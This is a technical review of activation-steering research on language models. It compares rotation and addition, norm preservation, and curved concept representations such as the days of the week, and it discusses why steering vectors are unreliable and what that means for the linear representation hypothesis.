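Replacing spherical geometry with Euclidean geometry lowered the TruthfulQA score by 2 points, with a standard deviation of about 1 point for each result. Removing the factor that weakens steering when an activation already leans towards truthfulness lowered the score by 13 points, even though the average step stayed the same. On this model, how the method divided the steering between tokens mattered much more than whether it moved activations along arcs.

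The large drop on GSM8K in the Euclidean version comes from the gate, which let through much more steering on mathematics prompts. Curvature is unlikely to be the cause, because neighbours on a sphere have the same order by arc length as by chord length, so a gate that compares distances by rank should hardly change. However, if the Euclidean version did not normalise the activations, its distances would also reflect differences in norm between short questions and long mathematics prompts.

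The benefit of adjusting the dose to the concept score varies between models. On Llama and Mistral, making the dose independent of the concept score lowered the TruthfulQA result by more than 6 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the result from 68.4% to 71.2%, higher than with any version that adjusted the dose. These tests also changed the average steering strength, so the gain on Qwen may have come from weaker steering.

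### Steering every token to the same concept score

Aparin and Gaintseva designed a cleaner comparison of six operations. They applied the same difference-of-means direction at the same layer for every operation, and matched the operations by concept score instead of by coefficient. Their experiments covered seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, with target scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

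| Operation | Keeps the norm? | Same final score for every token? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed multiple of the direction (CAA) | No | No |
| The same, then restore the norm | Yes | No |
| Add the multiple that gives each token the target score | No | Yes |
| Rotate each token to the target score | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate each token by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Rotate to the target score, then multiply the length by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

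For the operations without a common final score, they searched for the coefficient or angle that gave the right average. They then measured how much steering changed the intended behaviour, how well the model predicted 200 Wikipedia passages, and how many of 300 MMLU questions it answered correctly.

Rotating to a target score and adding the matching multiple of the steering vector produce the same direction, so any difference between them must come from length. At low scores, the two methods had similar effects on all three measures. At high scores, rotation increased perplexity much more and usually reduced MMLU accuracy more. The effect on the intended behaviour was about the same on average, although it varied between models and datasets. So when the angles are equal, preserving the norm exactly is a disadvantage under strong steering.

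By contrast, restoring the norm after ordinary CAA left behaviour and perplexity close to those of CAA alone at every average score. This is strong evidence against the idea that addition harms a model mainly by making activations too long, because shortening them afterwards should then have undone much of the harm.

Rotation by a fixed angle also keeps the norm, but it caused far higher perplexity than renormalised CAA when the average score was high, because it moves tokens that already lean towards the concept further than addition does. Suppose both methods move an activation at 90 degrees to the concept direction to 46 degrees, which corresponds to a score of about 0.7. At the same doses, addition moves an activation at 60 degrees to about 31 degrees, while rotation moves it to 16. The part of the activation unrelated to the concept then has 51% of the total length after addition and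 28% after rotation. Rotation moves any activation that starts within 44 degrees exactly onto the concept direction, which removes the unrelated part completely.

Giving every token the same final score avoids this problem, but it doesn't always change the activations less. It rotates tokens most when they start furthest from the concept, even if the concept is irrelevant to them. For example, a comma in a film review would end up with the same positivity score as the word "wonderful". A fixed coefficient preserves more of the original variation between tokens.

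### Why a longer activation can help

To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation to the target score and then multiplied its length by a number β between 0.9 and 1.2. The table shows perplexity relative to the unsteered model, averaged over models and datasets. The last column gives the β at which the part of the activation unrelated to the concept would keep its original length, assuming the activation starts at a right angle to the concept direction.

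| Target score | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | β that keeps the unrelated part at full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 1.40 |

At a target score of 0.7, lengthening the activations by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8. Perplexity fell in all 70 test runs, and the effect on the intended behaviour changed by less than 2 points. But perplexity was still 83.5 times as high as normal, so the model was unusable with or without the extra length. At a score of 0.3, where perplexity rose by a more tolerable 70%, extra length made almost no difference.

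Steering beyond a target score of 0.3 also brought little benefit. Rotation without extra length improved the intended behaviour by 6.0 points at 0.3, 6.7 points at 0.5 and 3.5 points at 0.7. A researcher using these results would probably stop near 0.3, where the choice between addition and rotation hardly matters. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, was more sensitive to steering. At a target score of 0.5, its perplexity was 19 times the normal value without extra length and 11 times with β = 1.2.

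Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that the norm limits how much information an activation can hold, which they call representational capacity. If the norm is fixed and the concept takes up most of it, less would remain for everything else. An activation with a larger norm would have room for both.

Multiplying the whole activation by 1.2 can't literally make more room for other information in the next block's normalised input, because it doesn't change the proportions of the activation. At a target score of 0.7, the concept part is 70% as long as the whole activation and the unrelated part is 71% as long (by Pythagoras' theorem, the squares add up to one), with or without the multiplication.

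An activation's length matters only on the skip path, where a block's output turns a longer activation less. Strong steering gives the later blocks unusual inputs, so their outputs may be partly nonsense. Extra length would then help, because those outputs would turn the activation less. The same effect could explain why extra length slightly increased perplexity at a target score of 0.1. When steering is weak, the later blocks' outputs are still useful, and reducing their influence makes the model's predictions worse.

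Later blocks may also depend on the old contents of the stream keeping their original size, for example to cancel them. Rotation to a score of 0.7 shrinks the unrelated part to 71% of its length, and β = 1.2 brings it back to 86%. The values in the last column of the table match addition and restore it completely. The capacity explanation is partly right in this sense, since more of the original information survives relative to what the later blocks add.

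Testing values of β well above 1.4 could separate these two accounts. Perplexity at a target score of 0.7 should start to rise again beyond 1.4 if later blocks mainly depend on the old contents at their original size, but it could keep falling for longer if the extra length mainly protects the activation from bad outputs.

Neither account explains why restoring the norm did so little harm to ordinary CAA. At an average score of 0.7, CAA also lengthens activations considerably, so removing the added length should have done more harm. The first token may explain the difference. Its norm is so large that CAA's fixed coefficient hardly rotates it, whereas methods that set a score for every token rotate it as much as any other. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so rotating it could degrade the outputs of all the following blocks, and the added length would then matter more as protection.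 Repeating the experiment without steering the first token would test this explanation.

### Replacing rotation with addition inside one method

A fair test of geometry would change only how a method moves the activation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, come close to this in an experiment on safety. Their method, CAM-Steer, estimates how strongly a prompt belongs to each of seven categories of harm, such as violence or fraud. It combines the safety directions for those categories into one and rotates the last prompt token's activation towards it, by an angle that depends on the estimated risk. They then replaced parts of the method and measured how often the model responded safely to harmful prompts.

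| Version | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.8% | 92.7% | 97.5% |
| Addition instead of rotation | 87.4% | 83.6% | 95.9% |
| The same rotation angle for all prompts it steers | 89.0% | 88.1% | 96.5% |

This is the best evidence for rotation from a controlled change to a single method. Replacing rotation with addition made results worse on all three models, and by more than using a fixed angle did. Wang and colleagues conclude that rotation is more effective.

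Addition could have produced exactly the same directions as rotation. CAM-Steer's combined direction is at right angles to the activation, so adding a vector of length r tan θ to an activation of norm r turns it by θ. If the additive version instead used a vector of length rθ, the length of the arc it replaced, it would turn the activation by 38 degrees instead of 45, or 46 instead of 60. Part of the 9-point drop on Llama could therefore reflect weaker steering. The added vector also lengthens the activation, which makes it harder for later blocks to strengthen the safe response.

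In the same paper, CAA did better than another rotation method, ORBIT. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model responded safely to 72% of harmful prompts without steering, 87% with CAA and 77% to 79% with the two versions of ORBIT. But CAA made the model refuse more harmless requests. It scored 85% on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, while CAM-Steer scored 96%. On Qwen3-8B, with prompts that combined several kinds of harm, CAA and both versions of ORBIT left the model slightly less safe than without steering.

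ORBIT can rotate only the part of an activation that already lies in its subspace, so a low score for ORBIT doesn't count against rotation in general. The low score does show that keeping the norm doesn't guarantee a good result. CAM-Steer and ORBIT both keep the norm (in ORBIT's case, without its optional boost), yet their scores on Llama differed by at least 14 points.

### Rotation to the least damaging point

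COAST rotates an activation to the point that has the target score and should disturb other features least. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with slerp on four models over a range of strengths. The two methods' average accuracy on six small benchmarks never differed by more than 0.4 points. Perplexity was equal or lower with COAST, by at most 0.11. COAST changed the intended behaviour slightly more often on three models and less often on one.

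Both methods target a chosen cosine, so this comparison isolates the choice of point on the sphere, which seems to matter little here. The near tie fits a test by Aparin and Gaintseva, who moved activations away from the slerp solution while keeping the norm and the concept score fixed. A shift of about 11 degrees in the unrelated part raised perplexity by 22% to 23% on average. Perplexity rose more when the shift was along directions in which activations vary a lot, which is consistent with COAST's weighting. Slerp gave the lowest perplexity in nearly every case, so there may be little room for COAST to improve on it.

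Nguyen and colleagues found that COAST preserved up to 20 points more accuracy than Activation Addition at the same rate of steering success. On Gemma-2-9B-it, addition reduced the model's performance by 10% to 20% when it succeeded 30% to 40% of the time. Angular Steering preserved performance on that model but succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Since slerp performed almost as well as COAST, the advantage over addition can't come mainly from COAST's search for the least damaging point. It could come from keeping the norm, but slerp and COAST also adjust the size of the change for every activation, while Activation Addition uses a fixed coefficient. This difference should matter especially on Gemma-2-9B-it, where norms vary more than in any other model that Aparin and Gaintseva measured. A coefficient large enough to turn the longest activations would overwhelm the shortest ones. Adding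 whatever multiple of the steering vector gives each token the target score would remove this disadvantage, but Nguyen and colleagues did not include that method in their baselines.

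## What if the concept itself lies on a curve?

If the values of a concept lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves the curve. A rotation usually leaves it too, because few such curves are arcs of a great circle. For ordered concepts such as the days of the week, steering along a fitted curve gives more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. There is much less evidence of a curve for behaviours such as power-seeking, where steering vectors seem to fail mainly because the examples used to build them point in different directions.

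In 2024, work by Joshua Engels and colleagues made the circle of weekdays the standard example of a concept manifold. They also showed that the circle affects a model's answers, by overwriting the model's position on it and getting a different day. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model keeps count of the characters in the current line, and the activations for successive counts follow a winding curve through a few dimensions. A winding curve can keep many counts apart in a small space, whereas a straight line would have to be very long to do the same.

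### A circle that slerp cuts across

Suppose the mean activation for weekdays has length 10, and the seven days lie on a circle of radius 2 around its tip, in a plane perpendicular to the mean. Every point on the circle has length √(100 + 4), or about 10.2, so these activations lie exactly on a sphere around the origin. On a globe with the mean pointing to the North Pole, the circle is the parallel at about 79 degrees north.

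Additive steering moves an activation to the opposite side of the circle in a straight line through the circle's centre. Slerp keeps the norm at 10.2 and follows the great circle over the Pole, which is 0.2 above the centre and in the same direction from the origin. After normalisation, the next block therefore receives the same input from either point.

The straight path has length 4, the slerp path 4.03 and the route around the circle 6.28. Slerp follows the curvature of the sphere, which adds less than 1% to the straight-line distance, but not the curvature of the concept, which adds 57%.

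Short moves are much less of a problem. The straight path from Monday to Tuesday never gets more than 0.2 from the circle, while the path from Monday to Thursday gets 1.55 away, which is most of the distance to the centre.

Suppose a simple model scores each day by how far the activation lies from the centre in that day's direction. Tuesday or Wednesday has the highest score for two thirds of the route around the circle from Monday to Thursday, but for only 29% of the straight path. In the middle of the straight path, the gaps between the scores are also about a fifth of their size on the circle, so the model would spread its probability over many days.

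### Fitting a curve to the days of the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with all seven starting days and steps of one to seven days, which makes 49 prompts. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and fitted a curve in three steps:

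1. They used principal component analysis to reduce the activations to the 64 directions in which they vary most.
2. They averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer, which gave one centroid for each day.
3. They joined the seven centroids with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces.

A spline can pass through any seven points, so the fit alone is no evidence that the model uses a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to the seven days and to everything else, then took the square root of each probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the squares of these roots do too, so every output lies exactly on a unit sphere. This sphere is unrelated to the norms of activations.

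The days lay in order around a loop in both spaces. The researchers repeated this for months, which also form a loop, and for letters of the alphabet and ages, which lie on open curves. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the behaviour curve, followed by the results of steering.

| Task | Correlation, measuring along the activation curve | Correlation, measuring in a straight line | Departure from natural outputs, steering along the curve | Departure, steering in a straight line |
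|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look, and the steering results are better evidence. For letters and ages, the researchers gave both splines the correct order. If neighbouring values are about equally far apart on each curve, distance along either one is roughly proportional to the number of steps, so the two distances must be highly correlated.

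### How far straight steering strays from natural outputs

For each pair of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the model's activation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line. They recorded the output at each step, averaged over 16 prompts. Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

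The departure from natural outputs compares the steered probabilities p with the nearest point q on the behaviour curve:

D = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

D is zero if the two are identical, and the table adds it up over the 50 steps. For weekdays, straight steering has an average D of 0.019 per step, the same as moving about 4% of the probability to an answer that normally has none. For ages, the equivalent is 42% for straight steering and 19% for steering along the curve. Straight steering between weekdays is only slightly unnatural on average, but the unnatural outputs are concentrated in the middle of the path. D also misses some problems, since a sudden jump from Monday to Thursday adds nothing to it if the outputs before and after are both natural.

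The two methods differ in more than the path. Steering along the curve changes only the 64 main directions and leaves the rest of the prompt's activation alone. The straight version replaces the entire activation with a point between two centroids, which removes everything specific to the prompt. Some of the difference in results could come from this replacement. A straight path within the same 64 directions would be a fairer comparison, and adding slerp would show directly whether rotation helps.

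Curves can bend much more than a circle. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict video frames of a simulated car in a valley. The activations for the car's different positions lay on a curve that folded back on itself, so distant positions could have nearly the same activation. Straight-line distances had a correlation of only 0.06 with distances along the behaviour curve. Halfway along a straight path, the predicted frames showed a blurred car.

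### Paths derived from behaviour

Wurgaft and colleagues then ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and used an optimiser to search for activations that would make Llama produce the outputs along it. The search started from the straight line between the two centroids and could change the activations in 32 of the 64 directions.

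The resulting paths bent towards the fitted activation curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The corresponding scores were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. Since the optimisation started from the straight line and targeted only natural outputs, this is good evidence that the bend in the activations affects the model's behaviour.

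It doesn't show that natural outputs require activations on the curve. The scores ignore departures in any direction in which the fitted path doesn't extend. In the experiments on months, letters and ages, the researchers also penalised unusual norms to keep the optimiser away from a "high-norm shortcut", which suggests that some activations far from the curve can produce much the same outputs.

The values of all these concepts have a known order, and the answer to each question is one of those values. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work. Nobody knows in advance what order the values of sycophancy should have, or whether it has such values.

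### Steering a model's estimate of an average

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a concept with continuous values. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a smooth curve, and those for different standard deviations lay along another.

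The researchers then took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. This should have produced predictions centred on 500 with the same spread as before. The centre did move to 500, but the spread grew much larger. Moving the activations along a spline through the intermediate averages largely preserved the spread. Using straight steering to change only the model's estimate of the mean would therefore also have made the model less certain.

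The spherical shape of activation space can't explain the extra spread. Sarfati and colleagues steered last-layer activations, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding remained. If two activations have the same norm, the token scores halfway between them are the averages of the two sets of scores, multiplied by a number slightly above 1 because normalisation lengthens the midpoint. Scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. For exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, the average is

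−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (4 × 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 × 100²) − 2

This describes a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, as intended. The multiplication would make it slightly narrower.

The extra spread must therefore come from predictions that aren't exactly normal, most likely in the tails. A normal distribution centred on 300 falls to 0.03% of its peak at 700. Suppose the model's predictions never fall below 0.7% of the peak. Halfway between the two activations, the number 300 would then be 61% as likely as 500, instead of 14%. If so, the activations do follow a curve, but its shape reflects how the model's predictions tail off, and rotation wouldn't follow it any better than addition does.

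Linear probes worked well on the same curve. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier with one output for each of nine means between 300 and 700, and its accuracy rose from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 was less accurate on other pairs of neighbouring means the further they were from that pair. A set of linear probes can identify positions along the whole curve, as it can for the months of the year, but a single direction works only locally.

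### Curveball Steering and kernels

The methods above need examples in a known order. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, proposed a curved method that needs only two contrasting sets, like difference of means. It relies on kernel principal component analysis, which expands each activation into a longer list that includes products of its coordinates and then finds the main directions in that larger space. With two coordinates and products of up to two of them, the expanded list is

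(x₁², x₂², √2 x₁x₂, √2 x₁, √2 x₂, 1)

The dot product of two such lists equals (x·y + 1)², so the computer can use this formula, called a kernel, without writing out the lists. A straight line in the expanded space generally corresponds to a curve in activation space.

Curveball Steering keeps the 20 main directions of the expanded space and computes a difference of means there. For each generated token, it converts the activation, adds a multiple of this difference and converts the result back. The conversion back is approximate, because most points in the expanded space don't correspond to any activation. Finally, the method restores the part of the original activation that the 20 directions didn't capture.

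Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball Steering on artificial data, with two classes on separate patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. They varied the curvature κ from 0.1 to 20 by giving the sphere a radius of 10/κ. At low curvature, Curveball Steering and straight steering performed similarly. Above a curvature of about 8, straight steering pushed points far from the data, while Curveball Steering kept them close. Across all combinations of curvature and steering strength, Curveball Steering got about as close to the target class as straight steering, or closer, in 73% of cases.

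This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because the sphere shrank while the range of steering strengths stayed the same. The radius fell from 100 at the lowest curvature to 0.5 at the highest, so the same added vector was 200 times as large relative to the smallest sphere as to the largest. Straight steering at that relative strength would also overshoot a small flat cluster. Curveball Steering also had a built-in advantage on the artificial data, because it converted points back by taking a weighted average of training points, which always lies in the region between them, however strong the steering.

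The next table gives the results on two small chat models. For the first four concepts, it shows the increase in the probability of the intended answer, in percentage points. For the others, it shows the increase in a trait score out of 100, which another language model assigned.

| Concept | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
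| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball Steering had a larger effect than straight steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, a smaller effect in 5, and the same effect in one. Some of the differences are hard to explain if each concept has a fixed shape. On corrigibility, for instance, its effect was 91 points larger on Phi but 4 points smaller on Llama. The table also doesn't include fluency, and a method can achieve a larger effect by making the text less fluent.

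Curveball Steering changes the dose as well as the path, because the same step in the expanded space moves some activations further than others. On Llama, activations tended to move further when their contrasting example was more distant for three concepts: self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54). For corrigibility, where the method did worse, the correlation was −0.42. So its results on these four concepts may depend on how well it sets the dose for each token, as the gains of several rotation methods did.

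### What a distance in a latent space measures

Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature in the activations themselves. They trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and reconstruct it from the code. For random pairs of activations, they computed the length of the shortest path between their codes, measured by how much the reconstructed activation changes along it. They divided this length by the straight-line distance between the codes. Many of the ratios were far above 1, and the ratios differed between concepts. The researchers treat this as evidence against a flat activation space.

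On a sphere, an arc is at most 1.57 times as long as its chord, and for typical pairs of activations in current models, at most about 1.06 times as long. If these were ratios of arcs to chords, values far above 1.57 would mean that the activations bend much more sharply than a sphere's surface.

But the ratio divides a length in activation space by a length in code space, and the two spaces have different scales. If the activations lay on a straight line and the network reconstructed them by multiplying each code by 5, every ratio would be 5, although nothing is curved. Some difference in scale is almost inevitable, because training pushes the codes towards a standard spread of about 1, however widely the activations are spread. One concept could have a higher ratio than another only because its activations vary more. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the autoencoders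 disagree, which tend to have little data.

Dividing by the straight-line distance between the two reconstructed activations would remove the scale problem. Without that correction, we can't tell from the ratios whether the activations are curved, let alone whether they are more curved than a sphere.

### Predicting which steering vectors will fail

Raval and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues both suggest that curvature explains why steering vectors are unreliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, documented the problem on Llama 2 7B Chat, using Contrastive Activation Addition and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. The related paper *Understanding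 (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports a share between 29% and 43% for each of several ways of writing the training prompts.

Braun found two properties of the training examples that predict how well a vector will work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the differences of the individual pairs. The other is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector:

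d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two classes along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. Behaviours with high agreement and a high d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with the steering effect ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. Directional agreement did almost as well (0.63 to 0.82). The intrinsic dimension of the differences, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, was a poor predictor (0.16 to 0.39). This isn't evidence against curvature,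 because a circle and a straight line both have an intrinsic dimension of 1.

### Curved or merely scattered?

Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable because the model represents many behaviours non-linearly, and a single direction is too simple to capture them. A curved concept would produce low directional agreement. For example, the seven steps from one day of the week to the next have the same length but point in different directions. They add up to zero, so their difference of means is also zero.

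Even in a flat space, scattered examples have low agreement. Suppose each pair's difference has a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3 in a random direction. The cosine between a single difference and the shared direction is then 1/√10, or 0.32. But if we average the differences over 250 pairs, as Braun did, the random parts shrink to about 3/√250 = 0.19, and the steering vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the shared direction.

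A gentle curve, on the other hand, hardly lowers the agreement. If the differences turn steadily through 60 degrees from one end of the curve to the other, their average cosine with the steering vector is still 0.95. The average falls to 0.32 only if they turn through more than 260 degrees. Low agreement therefore requires either a strongly curved concept or a lot of scatter.

Bhattarai and Alhanai give another reason to suspect scatter. They built artificial activations as sums of fixed directions, one for the concept and many for unrelated features, so the concept was linear. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the steering vector and the true direction. The statistic that predicts steering success in real models therefore also predicts how accurately a difference of means recovers the concept's direction, even when the concept has no curvature.

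Having too few examples is probably not the main problem in real models. For most of Braun's 36 behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were part of the 500, so the two vectors look more alike than vectors from independent samples would. Still, the vectors seem fairly stable at 250 pairs. A stable vector can still be wrong if the examples with the behaviour also differ consistently from those without it in some other way.

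Braun's comparison of seven kinds of training prompt is harder to reconcile with either explanation. Adding instructions or worked examples greatly increased the agreement, and with instructions and no answer letter in the prompt, as few as ten pairs were enough for a stable vector. But the vectors didn't steer any better. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosines as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. If poor estimation were the cause, such different vectors should have failed on different behaviours. Agreement seems to result from whatever makes a behaviour easy to steer, since raising it by other means didn't improve steering.

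Part of the link between agreement and steering may also come from differences in steering strength. In the example with parts of length 1 and 3, each pair's difference has a length of 3.2, but the average difference has a length of only about 1 because the random parts cancel. Braun added each vector without rescaling it, so behaviours with scattered examples received weaker steering. This could explain smaller average effects, but not why steering backfires on so many questions.

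Braun used linear classifiers to find directions along which the positive and negative activations did not overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This does not establish that the behaviours are linear, because the overlap was measured on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, and each had 4,096 coordinates. In a space that large, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of 1,000 points, so the result is compatible with any geometry. Testing the classifiers on new questions would be more informative.

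A better way to tell curvature from scatter is to check whether the difference for a pair depends on where the pair starts. It does on a curve, where the current position determines the direction of the next step, but not with pure scatter. Raval and colleagues came close to this test when they divided the examples of uncorrigible answers into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors differed considerably from the overall one and formed groups of their own.

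Answer letters could produce the same pattern. In two-choice questions, one example in each pair ends in "A" and the other in "B". If the recorded activations reflect the letter, the examples form two clusters, and the differences within pairs include a step from A to B in one cluster and from B to A in the other. Repeating the test separately for each letter, on held-out questions, would show how much of the variation curvature could still explain. So far, the evidence that curvature harms steering is good for weekdays, ages and estimated averages, but weak for the behaviours people usually want to steer.

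## What does curvature imply for the linear representation hypothesis?

Normalisation puts activations on a sphere, but this is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis because an activation divided by its length is still a weighted sum of the same concept directions. A concept manifold is a counterexample to the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a single direction, but not to weaker versions that let a concept occupy a plane or a larger flat subspace. We can't easily tell which version holds for a given model, because linear probes can succeed on curved activations and the angle between two concepts depends on how we measure it.

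### Versions of the hypothesis

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three claims about a concept such as male versus female. The subspace claim is that the differences between matching words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", are all parallel. The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read the concept from the model's internal vector. The intervention claim is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing any other concept that can vary independently of it, such as whether the text is in English or French.

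These claims concern one concept at a time. Lee and colleagues contrast a strong hypothesis, that models represent all their features as directions, with a weak one, that they represent some of them that way. A single counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis but not the weak one, which doesn't specify which features it covers. They propose that a testable claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of texts. It should also state whether the feature is merely recoverable from the activations or affects the output.

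Another version describes whole activations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives two rules for it: the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors, and scaling a feature scales its vector. An activation is then

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ + …

where each c is the direction of a feature and each a is its strength, which is usually assumed to be zero for most features in any one text.

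### Straight features on a sphere

Dividing h by its norm divides every feature's strength by the same number. Suppose two features at right angles have strengths 3 and 4. The norm is 5, so the strengths become 0.6 and 0.8. If a third feature, at right angles to both, appears with strength 12, the norm rises to 13 and the first two strengths shrink to 0.23 and 0.31. Their ratio is still 3 to 4, and their strengths in the residual stream don't change. The next block receives a weighted sum of the same directions, but the weights give each feature's strength only relative to the rest of the activation.

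Normalisation can also make straight features look curved. Mixtures of two features in different proportions fill a flat wedge in the residual stream, but normalising them projects them onto an arc of a great circle. Someone who found this arc might mistake two linear features for one curved concept.

Nearly constant norms in the residual stream are little evidence against the subspace version. A line meets a sphere in at most two points, which are mirror images of each other. If norms were exactly constant, and "king" and "queen" differed only along the male–female direction, their components along it would have to be equal in size and opposite in sign. But real norms vary. If "king" has norm 10 and a component of 1 along that direction, and "queen" differs only in having a component of 3, then "queen" has a norm of 10.4, well within the ordinary variation.

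The measurement version also holds, since a flat boundary can cut a cap off a sphere. The intervention version holds only approximately if a normalisation layer follows. When a steering vector lengthens the activation, normalisation shrinks the activation's other features, much as entropy neurons shrink the gaps between token scores. This doesn't affect Park and colleagues' theorems, because they concern the vector that the unembedding receives, which isn't normalised again.

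### Is a curved concept still linear?

The circle of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, because a single direction cannot distinguish all the days by their position on the circle. Yao and colleagues reply that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. The circle lies in a plane, which is a linear object just as a line is.

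That reply needs a limit on the number of dimensions. Any seven points lie in a flat subspace of at most six dimensions through their mean, so the seven days of the week must lie in one too. It is informative that two dimensions are enough to capture their circle. If a curve kept turning into new dimensions, so that every value needed its own, calling it linear would tell us nothing about its shape.

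Another reply is to treat each value as its own feature. According to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), the days as a whole may not be one-dimensional, but Monday is still a linearly separable point among them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that if one-dimensional features are the basic units, researchers should be able to rebuild the circle from them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found that ordered circles like that of the months can arise when a network compresses one-dimensional features. For example, the network could give each month its own direction in a plane, 30 degrees from the next, so that the tips of the twelve vectors form a circle. The paper allows that features that encode a value could be an exception.

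This second reply seems stronger for months than for quantities, because a model could plausibly have a separate feature for each of the twelve months. For a character count or the average of a list of numbers, it would need a separate feature for each of many values, and describing the curve would be simpler.

### Circles bend, spheres are intrinsically curved

A circle and a sphere are curved in different senses. You can cut a loop of wire and straighten it without stretching it. Measuring distances along the wire would therefore reveal only that the loop closes, not that it bends. The loop's curvature is extrinsic, meaning that it depends on how the wire bends through the surrounding space.

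A sphere also has intrinsic curvature, which surveyors could detect without leaving the surface. For example, a triangle joining the North Pole to two points on the Equator 90 degrees of longitude apart has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees instead of 180. Because of this curvature, no flat map of the globe can keep all the distances right.

A concept with one varying value, such as age or the day of the week, traces a curve and so has no intrinsic curvature, however much the curve winds. A concept with two varying values can also be intrinsically flat. For example, if the days of the week and the months lie on circles in separate planes at right angles to each other, the combinations of a day and a month form a torus with no intrinsic curvature.

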